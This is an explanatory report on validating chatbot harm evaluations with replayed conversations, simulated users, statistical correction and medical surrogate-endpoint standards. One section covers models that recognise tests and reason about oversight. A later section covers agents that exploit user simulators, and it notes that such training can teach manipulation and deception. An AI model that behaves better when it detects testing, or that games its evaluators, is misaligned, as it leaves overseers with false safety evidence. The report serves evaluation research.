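Suppose GPT-5.4 actually misbehaves 40 times in 100,000 replies, but only 20 times when replayed on its own conversations and 16 times when replayed on the old ones. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2 and the old prefixes lower it by a further factor of 1.25, for a total error of a factor of 2.5. If the old conversations had given 30 instead, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the total error would have been a factor of about 1.3 even though the environment error was still a factor of 2.

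Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. Models that use tools are harder to test this way, because a search result or a file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, the team used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the team gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code, and records of past tool results, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

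This is mostly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can repair a test environment. The small prefix error is harder to rely on. It means that comparability, in the medical sense, held between closely related models that people used in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would survive a sudden change in what a model can do. If a health chatbot gains a memory and patients start confiding in it, conversations with the old version won't contain those confidences.

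The forecasts also cover only one reply at a time, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each prefix. One reply may be enough to estimate how common these 20 behaviours are, since simulating more turns didn't help. But it can't show how a conversation would have gone if the new model had been more flattering from the start. To test that, a person or a simulated user has to write the user's responses to the new model.

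Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replaying WildChat conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A small developer with no users yet could use a similar method. But WildChat comes from people using ChatGPT, and a charity's WhatsApp service for pregnant women may receive very different messages.

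### Models that recognise a test

One clear advantage of replay over most artificial tests is that models are less likely to recognize it as a test. A model that can tell it's being tested may behave better than it would with real users, and so look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked it whether each was a test or real use.

| Source | Classified as a test |
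|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Six groups of traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The giveaways were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge, so the team also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about how they might be judged or overseen. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% to 76% of the tests designed to catch scheming or cheating. In those tests, the thoughts also influenced the models' decisions much more often.

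This study did not include conversations with simulated users. They may well be easy to recognise too, since the detector in Google's shopping experiment identified simulated shoppers 99% of the time. A developer can check this with little effort by mixing simulated conversations with real ones and having the chatbot's own model sort them.

### From misbehaviour to harm

OpenAI's check compares one count of graded replies with another. The same grader produces the forecast and the "real" rate, so its mistakes affect both. If it misses half of the replies that encourage emotional reliance, both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The counts also measure only the model's behavior. Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation showed that a model can use three times as many manipulative tactics without a matching increase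 in its influence on people.

An AI can harm people without any misbehaviour that an evaluator could count. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People did better with an AI's help, but when they lost it after about ten minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. An AI that gives quick, correct and polite answers shows none of the 20 behaviours on OpenAI's list. It would get full marks on a benchmark, and it would look successful even in a trial of how well people perform *with* the AI.

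These effects appeared within minutes, and it isn't known whether they last or grow. Liu and colleagues could detect them only because they measured what people did after the conversation. Similarly, a developer might learn from replayed conversations that the new health chatbot calls chest pain a pulled muscle in 30 of every 100,000 conversations, up from 10 with the old one. That would be reason enough to fix it, but the developer can't tell how many more people would stay at home because of it without knowing what patients do after they read the reply.

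## How many real people are still needed to correct a simulation?

The developer needs some evidence from real people to learn how many people a chatbot would keep at home. Statisticians can combine data from a small group of volunteers with data from thousands of simulated patients without letting the simulation's mistakes distort the result.

### Measuring the error and removing it

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for machine-learning predictions of any kind, from protein structures to census data. Suppose the developer has short descriptions of 10,300 registered users and picks 300 of them at random for a study.

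1. A language model plays each of the other 10,000 users in a conversation with the chatbot, and 20% of these simulated patients stay at home.
2. The 300 volunteers imagine having chest pain and use the chatbot themselves, and 29% say they would stay at home.
3. The model also plays each of the 300 volunteers. Only 18% of these simulated patients stay at home, so the simulation is 11 percentage points too low.
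4. The developer removes the error by adding 11 points to the 20%, which gives a corrected estimate of 31%.

If Y is a person's real answer and f is the simulated answer for the same person, the calculation is

corrected estimate = average of f over the 10,000 + average of (Y − f) over the 300.

The result is 2 points higher than the 300 volunteers' own 29% because the simulation suggests they happened to be a little more cautious than the other users.

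The corrected estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the developer repeated the study many times. With random selection, the expected value of f is the same in both groups, so it cancels out:

E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y].

This correction works however bad the simulation is. If the model's choices were random, with even odds, about half of the simulated patients would stay at home in both groups. The developer would find that the simulation was about 21 points too high, subtract that, and end up near 29% again, though with more random error.

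The cancellation requires both groups to come from the same population. Even ten thousand invented personas must have the same mix of characteristics as the people the volunteers represent. Suppose the volunteers are young, the other users are old, and the model sends 15% of young patients and 25% of old ones home. That 10-point gap would enter the estimate even if age made no difference to real people. Reweighting can fix this if the developer knows how the groups differ. The model also must not have learned from the volunteers' answers, or its errors would look too small.

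Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, add that the method can't correct bias in the human sample. If careful people are more willing to volunteer, the corrected estimate will be too optimistic.

### How many people a simulation is worth

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) brought this method to experiments on human behaviour. In a mixed-subjects design, human answers are the gold standard and simulated answers only make the estimate more precise. The gain is easiest to understand as an *effective sample size*, the number of people needed for an equally precise estimate without simulation.

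Simulated answers also add noise, so using them at full strength can make the estimate worse. Researchers therefore multiply them by a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average of the 10,000 − simulated average of the 300).

In the example, a weight of 1 gives the full correction, 31%. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation and gives 29%, and a weight of 0.5 gives 30%. The best weight depends on r, the correlation between people's real answers and the simulated answers for the same people. With unlimited simulated data and the best weight, n people are worth

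n / (1 − r²).

The simulated answers account for a share r² of the variation between people, so the sample of volunteers only has to be large enough to average out the rest. The table applies this to 300 people. Its last column gives the total number of people the chest-pain experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting its 10-point effect, if the developer corrected each arm separately.

| Correlation (r) | Worth of 300 people, best weight | Worth of 300 people, weight of 1 | People needed to detect the effect |
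|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 150 | 580 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 188 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 | 440 |
| 0.9 | 1,579 | 1,500 | 110 |

If simulated answers vary as much as human ones, giving them a weight of 1 improves the estimate only when the correlation between the two is above 0.5. Running more simulations soon adds little. At a correlation of 0.5 and with the best weight, 300 people combined with 10,000 simulated patients give as precise an estimate as 396 people alone, and an infinite number of simulated patients would raise that only to 400.

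The formula uses the correlation across people in the same arm, so the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found across the effects of different treatments can't go into it. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation across people for the 164 outcomes of their mega-study. The average was 0.20, which would make a sample of 300 people as informative as one of 312.

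A simulation that doesn't help predict what particular people do, like the shuffled answers described earlier, doesn't reduce the number of real people needed, even if it gets the treatment effect exactly right. This is because the correction never relies on the simulation's averages, which makes it safe to use when they are wrong but also means it gains nothing when they are correct.

The best weight has to be estimated, and a small study can get it wrong. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for data following a bell curve, the method beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people. At a correlation of 0.2, the study needs at least 28 people. Using the same people to choose the weight and estimate the average can also make the result look more certain than it is. Splitting them into two halves avoids this but raises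 the minimum to about 55.

### Savings so far

Several teams have tried the method on real data, and the savings have been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 people's answers to correct simulated surveys about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two large American surveys. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) analysed two of the mega-study's experiments, a marketing email test and a test of a search engine on a large online platform.

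| Study | Outcome | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Broska and colleagues | Moral decisions | At most 13% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | Diet and opinions | 1% to 7% on average, depending on the method; 14% at best |
| Wei and Zhu | Health and opinions | Under 3% on average |
| Arbour and colleagues | Organ donation | 2% |
| | Choice of green energy | 16% |
| | Website visits after an email | 1% |
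| | Successful searches on the platform | 1% |

For green energy, the gain would make 600 participants as informative as about 695. That could be worthwhile if each participant cost hundreds of dollars, but it wouldn't change who can afford a study.

Correction was still much better than trusting the simulation. Arbour and colleagues compared each person's real choice with a simulation of the same person's choice in the other arm. In the green energy experiment, which changed the default option, this method showed a fall of 20 percentage points, while comparing real people across the arms showed a rise of 25. Using the simulated choices only to adjust the human comparison again gave a rise of 25 points, with a margin of error about 7% smaller. The researchers made this adjustment with ordinary regression, which automatically chooses how much weight to give the simulated choices. With a weight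 of 1, the variance of the estimate rose by 8% for green energy and 36% for organ donation.

Krsteski and colleagues report a seemingly larger improvement from correction, but most of the accuracy came from the 100 real people they used. Their four ways of simulating answers were off by 35% to 86% on average, and correction reduced this to between 3% and 5%. The average weight on the simulated answers was only 0.05 to 0.3, depending on the question, so the 100 people alone would have given nearly as precise an answer.

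Correcting an overall average doesn't correct the estimate for every group. In the diet survey, correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues checked, but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A developer worried about patients who can't afford an ambulance would need enough of those patients in the human sample to check their results separately.

Cheaper information often helped more than a language model's predictions. On the online platform, adjusting for each user's past activity cut the variance by 15.5%, and adding the language model's predictions raised this only to 16.4%. In Wei and Zhu's surveys, conventional statistical models trained on people's answers gained 7% to 12%. But these models need training data, which a developer may not have for a new question. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about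 as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people.

Better language models should increase the savings, but only up to the limit set by the random part of people's answers.

A developer can train the simulated users on human answers, but can't then use the same answers for correction. With 1,000 human answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the least biased estimates by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

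### How large should a pilot be?

Correction requires people who have used the chatbot under test, while calibration on past experiments does not. But calibration relies on the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability, which can fail for a new kind of chatbot, such as one with a memory. A human pilot could reveal the resulting error if it lasted long enough for the memory to matter. A developer can also calibrate on past experiments first and then use a pilot to correct the remaining error.

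Persson and colleagues give a rule for choosing the size of the pilot. The developer picks the number of participants, n, that minimises

total expected cost = n × c + N × ℓ × Pr(|estimate − true effect| > κ).

Here c is the cost per participant, N is the number of people who will use the product, and ℓ is the loss per user if the developer makes the wrong decision. The threshold κ is the smallest error that would matter. The estimate averages the simulated effect and the pilot's effect, with more weight on whichever is more precise. Unlike the correction above, this estimate relies partly on the simulated effect being accurate.

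Suppose each participant costs $20, the chatbot will have 100,000 users, and a wrong decision costs $5 per user, or $500,000 in total. An error above 5 percentage points would matter. Past experiments suggest that the simulation's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half the pilot's participants are assigned to the chatbot, where the true rate of staying at home is 30%, and half to a web search, where it is 20%.

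| Participants | Cost of pilot | Chance of an error above 5 points | Expected loss from a wrong decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 62% | $309,000 | $309,000 |
| 300 | $6,000 | 26% | $130,000 | $136,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 5.7% | $28,000 | $48,000 |
| 1,500 | $30,000 | 2.1% | $11,000 | $41,000 |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $61,000 |

The best pilot has about 1,500 participants. A smaller one would cost less to recruit but risk too many wrong decisions. Doubling the size to about 3,000 would cost another $30,000 and reduce expected losses by only about $10,000.

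A pilot of 1,500 people is already an experiment, and in this example it makes the simulation nearly pointless. Without the simulation, the same pilot would have a 2.4% chance of a serious error instead of 2.1%, and the total cost would be about $42,000. The simulation is worth as much as 74 participants, whatever the size of the pilot, so it helps a pilot of 50 far more than one of 1,500.

Persson and colleagues reply that the right pilot size depends on the stakes. If a wrong decision cost $5,000 in total instead of $500,000, the cheapest choice here would be no pilot, and the simulation would be the developer's only evidence. They recommend larger pilots when mistakes are costly, when the simulated sample differs more from the human data used for calibration, and when the product is less like earlier ones. For a novel product with high stakes, they suggest using the simulation only to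 generate ideas. A health chatbot that might lead people having heart attacks to stay home surely belongs in this category.

The rule depends on the assumed standard deviation of the simulation's errors. If it were 2 points instead of 10, the $500,000 decision wouldn't justify a pilot either. A developer can estimate it from past experiments, but has to guess for a truly new chatbot. A developer who guesses too low may skip the pilot that would have revealed the mistake. Even 10 points may be too low. Peng and colleagues calculate that an uncorrected average from their digital twins was about as accurate as the average of ten people.

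Estimating the loss per user also requires deciding whose losses count. The developer pays for the pilot, but patients suffer most of the harm from a bad release. A company that counts only its own refunds and lawsuits will choose a pilot that is too small.

Correcting a simulation of rare harms takes far more people than any of these examples used. If a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 1,000, a study of 300 people has a 74% chance of including no one who is harmed. The developer then couldn't tell a simulation that predicts no harm from one that predicts the right amount. The study would need 10,000 people to expect even ten cases.

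## What evidence should each use of simulated users require?

A developer can start fixing a health chatbot the same day a simulated patient gets it to call crushing chest pain a pulled muscle. The developer needs much stronger evidence to announce that the chatbot is safe. Medicine handles such differences by validating a surrogate for one context of use at a time. AI evaluation has no equivalent, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a field with virtually no established standards of best practice.

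The scheme below is a proposal that combines medicine's rules with the evidence on simulated users. No regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Decision | Minimum evidence | Tolerable error | What disqualifies the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find failures to repair | A dangerous reply from the product as people will use it, which an expert has read | Many false alarms, since each costs only reading time | The reply appears only in the test setup, or only after messages no real user would write |
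| Choose what to test on people | In past experiments, the simulation picked out changes that affected people more often than a cheap rule did | Some wrong picks and some misses, if a few rejected candidates also go to people | It picks no better than chance, or rejected candidates never get a human test |
| Rank similar systems | Across many past comparisons, simulated differences predicted differences in a human outcome | A risk of choosing the more harmful system that the developer fixed in advance, such as 5% | The order changes with the simulator, its prompt or the grader, or one system is of a new kind |
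| Estimate the size of a harm | A study of people using this system, large enough to correct the simulation | A margin so narrow that both ends lead to the same decision | No human data on this system, or none on the people most at risk |
| Declare a system safe | A controlled study of what people do or suffer, then monitoring after release | An upper limit on extra harm that is below a level fixed before the study | The case rests on simulated users alone, however good the scores |

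The requirements increase down the table because mistakes become more harmful and harder to notice. A false alarm about one reply wastes a few minutes of a clinician's time, but a wrong ranking can put the more harmful chatbot on the market without anyone finding out.

### Choosing what to test on people

Suppose the developer has 100 possible changes to the chatbot, of which 10 would affect what patients do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that language models have reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but have also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that weren't significant in people. A simulation with both rates would flag about 8 of the 10 changes that matter and 75 of the 90 that don't. Only about one in ten of the flagged changes would matter, which is no better than picking changes at random. The two rates may come from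 different models, so a typical simulation could do better, but the developer has to check whether its own does.

One possible low-cost approach is to run several simulators and send the results they disagree on to people. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with six language models that answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. When the models estimated differences between two countries, disagreement among them was a good warning sign of error. Given one wrong estimate and one right one, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 87% of the time.

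However, all six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and disagreement can't reveal an error that every model makes. Among the differences that Zerhoudi could clearly judge, 63.7% were off by more than 10 percentage points. If the fifth with the most disagreement had been tested on people instead, 54.8% of the rest would still have been off by that much. A developer should therefore treat disagreement between simulators as a reason to test on people, but not agreement as a reason to skip the test.

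### Ranking similar systems

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies medicine's trial-level association to the decision whether to ship a change. Companies usually check whether an automated grader agrees with human graders, or whether a benchmark ranks models as people do. Neither check shows whether an improvement in the score predicts an improvement for users. To learn that, companies need a set of past changes for which they measured both the effect on the score and the effect on users.

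Schultzberg derives a rule with two thresholds. A company releases a change if it raises the automated score by more than the upper threshold, which is a surrogate threshold effect, and drops the change if its effect on the score is below the lower threshold. The company tests anything in between in an experiment with people. In an invented example with a trial-level R² of 0.6 and a 10% limit on the risk of a wrong decision, the company could release 14% of changes and drop 6% without an experiment, but it would still need to test the other 80% with people.

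The rule was even stricter on real data. Schultzberg applied it to 183 of Upworthy's headline experiments, with a language model rating how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The R² was 0.023, and the upper threshold was 134 points, although two ratings can't differ by more than 100. The rule therefore sent every headline to an experiment. This shows that a company can set up a rule that requires an experiment when the evidence is poor. It doesn't show that automated scores are generally useless, because clarity was an odd predictor of clicks.

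The past comparisons must also be the same kind as the new one. Suppose small prompt edits all get low scores and barely help users, while new models all get high scores and help a lot. Across all these changes, the score seems to predict the benefit very well, even if it is useless for choosing between two prompt edits or two models. Schultzberg constructs a case in which two groups of changes each have an R² of zero but a squared correlation of 0.81 when combined. The developer should therefore decide which comparisons count as similar before calculating anything.

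A grader's mistakes can reverse a ranking if they affect one system more than the other. In another of Schultzberg's examples, 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are. The grader passes 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because it is biased against the new style. It also passes 5% of the bad replies from each version. The old version then scores 58.55% and the new one 58.30%, so the better version looks slightly worse. Running more conversations would make these scores more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking. To find the problem, people would have to grade a sample from each version.

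Errors by the simulated user can distort a ranking in the same way. *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated customers taking shortcuts that broke their instructions, while the test still counted the tasks as successes. The rate of these false positives reached 64.7% when one of the weaker models played the customer.

### Dangerous replies and clean results

One dangerous reply is enough to start a repair, because even an unrealistic simulated patient can reveal what the chatbot is able to write.

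A finding of no harm depends on many more assumptions, and if any of them is false, a chatbot with a perfect score can still hurt people. The simulated patients must have raised the situations that real patients bring, in words that real patients use. The grader must have been able to recognise a dangerous reply, and the chatbot must have behaved as it does with the public. Any harm must be detectable from the conversation.

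More simulated conversations don't solve this problem. If 30,000 of them contain no dangerous reply, the developer can be fairly confident that the chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with those simulated patients. But if the simulated patients always mention the pain in their arm and many real patients don't, the failure rate with real patients could be 1 in 100.

### Rare harms in human trials

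Studies of people also struggle to rule out rare harms. Suppose n people use a chatbot and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

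| People studied, none harmed | Upper 95% limit on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At $20 per participant, the largest of these studies would cost $600,000. A harm rate just below 1 in 10,000 would still mean almost 100 people harmed among a million users. If even one participant were harmed during the study, excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 47,000 participants. The rule works only for harms that hardly ever happen without the chatbot. Some people with chest pain stay at home even without a chatbot's advice, so measuring the chatbot's contribution requires a comparison group and far more participants.

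A human study does have one advantage over a simulation of the same size, because its participants can react in ways nobody anticipated. The developer could use this by releasing the chatbot in stages, first to 3,000 users and then to 30,000 if no one comes to harm. This works only if the developer follows up with users, because a chat log won't show later harm, such as a heart attack at home the next morning.

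Medical reporting rules already cover this limit. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) want every trial plan that relies on a surrogate to state whether the trial is large and long enough to capture potential harms. They quote an antibiotic trial plan that warns that 200 infants may be too few to detect a difference in side effects. If none of the 200 infants had a particular side effect, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 1.5%.

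They also recommend recording the outcome that matters even if the trial is too small to measure it well. In the BELLINI trial, the surrogate endpoint was how long multiple myeloma took to progress. The cancer drug venetoclax delayed progression, but more patients on the drug died. The investigators discovered this because they were also tracking survival, and they ended the trial early. Likewise, a pilot that measures whether people intend to go to hospital should also record any serious harm to them.

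### When a validation expires

A validation applies to a particular simulator. Persson and colleagues' proof holds the language model, its prompt and its settings fixed, so a developer who changes any of them can no longer assume that the old calibration works. Such a change can have a large effect. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models to imitate users from real conversations. AI assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic users than they had seemed to do before. Checking a new simulator takes fairly little work, because the developer can run it on older chatbots and compare the results with human data already on file. This comparison is not a valid check if the new model has learned those data in training.

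A new population or language usually calls for new human data, although some of what researchers learn in one place carries over. Zerhoudi measured the simulators' average error on each answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for five others. This cut the typical error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, which is still larger than the 10-point effect in the chest-pain experiment.

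For a new kind of chatbot, such as one with a memory, old human data can't show whether simulated users can stand in for real people. A minor edit to the chatbot's instructions may be similar enough to past edits for the old validation to hold. But if the developer releases every high-scoring minor edit without testing it on people, Schultzberg points out that high scores could stop predicting benefits to users without any visible change in the remaining experiments. Schultzberg's remedy is to test a random sample of the approved edits on people anyway.

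A validation can also stop holding when a new version of the chatbot recognises simulated users and responds to them more carefully than to real ones, so developers should check for this with each release.

### Training against the simulation

A simulation is no longer a reliable test of a chatbot that has trained on it. *Reinforcement learning* rewards a model for replies that score well, so the chatbot learns to give whatever replies score well with simulated patients. Some of what it learns will help real people, but some will exploit quirks of the simulator, such as accepting any answer that contains a helpline number.

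*LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking." In its example, one agent learned to complete tasks with a simulated user whose low temperature made it predictable, and another learned with a high-temperature user. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner, but its real ability at the tasks declined. The agent with the more varied user kept its ability.

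In a harm evaluation, the effects could be worse than wasted training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that models rewarded for pleasing simulated users can learn targeted manipulation and deception. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a method for training agents with simulated users, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the resulting agents on people. It also warns that higher rewards do not guarantee that users benefit, particularly when the agent's task is to persuade them.

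Developers who repair a chatbot by hand face a milder version of the same problem. If they rewrite its instructions until it passes all nine of their scenarios, those passes are little evidence that it would pass a tenth. They should keep some scenarios hidden from the people doing the repairs and test the chatbot on a simulator that wasn't used in its training. A simulator from a different company is better than reusing the same one, but it can't replace a test on people because of the errors Zerhoudi found in all six models.

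### What an evaluation report should disclose

Medicine has two checklists for trials that rely on a surrogate outcome. SPIRIT-Surrogate has nine items for trial plans, and the CONSORT-Surrogate checklist by Manyara and colleagues has eleven for finished reports. Both require researchers to say plainly that the main outcome is a surrogate, name the outcome it replaces, and give the evidence for relying on the surrogate.

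Oriana Ciani and colleagues propose three levels for grading that evidence in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. Level 3, the weakest, is biological plausibility, level 2 is an individual-level association, and level 1 is a trial-level association from randomised trials. For simulated patients, clinicians' opinion that they seem believable is level 3 evidence. Correctly predicting which people will stay at home is level 2, and correctly predicting how much each chatbot changes the number who stay at home is level 1.

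Adapted to simulated users, these rules suggest that a report should disclose:

- in its summary, that no people took part and which human outcome the simulation replaces
- why the developer used simulated users, and which other tests it considered
- the level of evidence for the simulation, and the systems, population and language that evidence came from
- the exact versions, prompts and settings of the chatbot, simulator and grader, and what information the simulated users had
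- the number of conversations and attempts, and the smallest simulated difference that would predict a difference in people
- whether anyone trained or repaired the chatbot with the same simulated users
- which harms the test could not have detected
- when a study of people will check the result, and whether outsiders can see the data.

The item on other tests matters because a developer could run several simulations and publish only the most flattering one. The item on the simulated users' information follows advice in *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026). The paper also recommends that researchers who simulate long periods show that small errors don't build up over repeated interactions.

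CONSORT-Surrogate also covers whether researchers told participants that the trial would measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues looked for a published example but found none. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be telling users that its safety evidence came from simulated people.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee good evidence. In 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, companies relied on 37 surrogate endpoints. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found evidence from randomised trials for only 11. Another 7 had observational evidence, 12 rested on clinical opinion and 7 had no stated support. A checklist would at least have made the 7 with no stated support easy to spot.

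### The dispute over acceptable uses

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They accept that simulated people vary too little, misrepresent some groups and are too eager to please, and that a simulation can match human answers for the wrong reasons and fail in unfamiliar situations. But they consider these problems solvable. Once the methods improve, they expect simulations to support complete studies, including some that would be impossible with people.

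The best evidence for simulated users is Hewitt and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real survey experiments. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects. However, members of the public predicted 84%, so most of the results were easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues note that nobody reported how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found surprising. They want researchers to publish simulated predictions and expert forecasts before collecting human data. AI developers could do the same before every human trial at little extra cost.

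*This human study* takes the stricter position that confirmatory claims need human data. Even a simulation that has matched people in many similar studies could be systematically biased in the next one. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also calls for clear limits on what researchers may claim from a simulation.

Both sides accept simulation for exploration, and neither would use it today to certify a chatbot as safe. They differ on whether a long record of correct predictions could ever be enough for a new case. Experience in medicine suggests it can be when the new case closely resembles the old ones, as with LDL cholesterol, a surrogate used to judge statins. Demanding certainty would rule out that surrogate, along with the ranking of similar chatbots that the scheme above allows. But for a new kind of chatbot, the stricter side is right that such a record is not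 enough. The argument that exploratory errors do little damage also has limits in harm evaluations, because a developer who overlooks an effect may injure people, not just lose an idea as a social scientist would.

A more practical objection to requiring human data is the delay it causes. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. The typical randomised trial had tested a model that was 21 months old when the results appeared, while the typical preprint had tested one that was 3 months old. A developer that waits for such trials may get strong evidence about a chatbot that is no longer in use.

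But slow trials were not the main cause. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a family of models that its maker had stopped developing. Trials of families still in development tested models about as recent as those in other kinds of study, although there were only 22 such trials. They suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model with a newer one. Researchers also need to record which version they used, which half of the randomised trials that named a model did not do.

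Delay does the most harm when the chatbot already in use is dangerous. Suppose it tells 1 in 50 patients with chest pain to rest, and a small fix stops this in every simulated conversation, including scenarios the team making the fix never saw. If the developer waited months for a trial, patients would keep getting advice it knows is wrong. The developer should release the fix at once and follow up with real patients to see whether more of them go to hospital.
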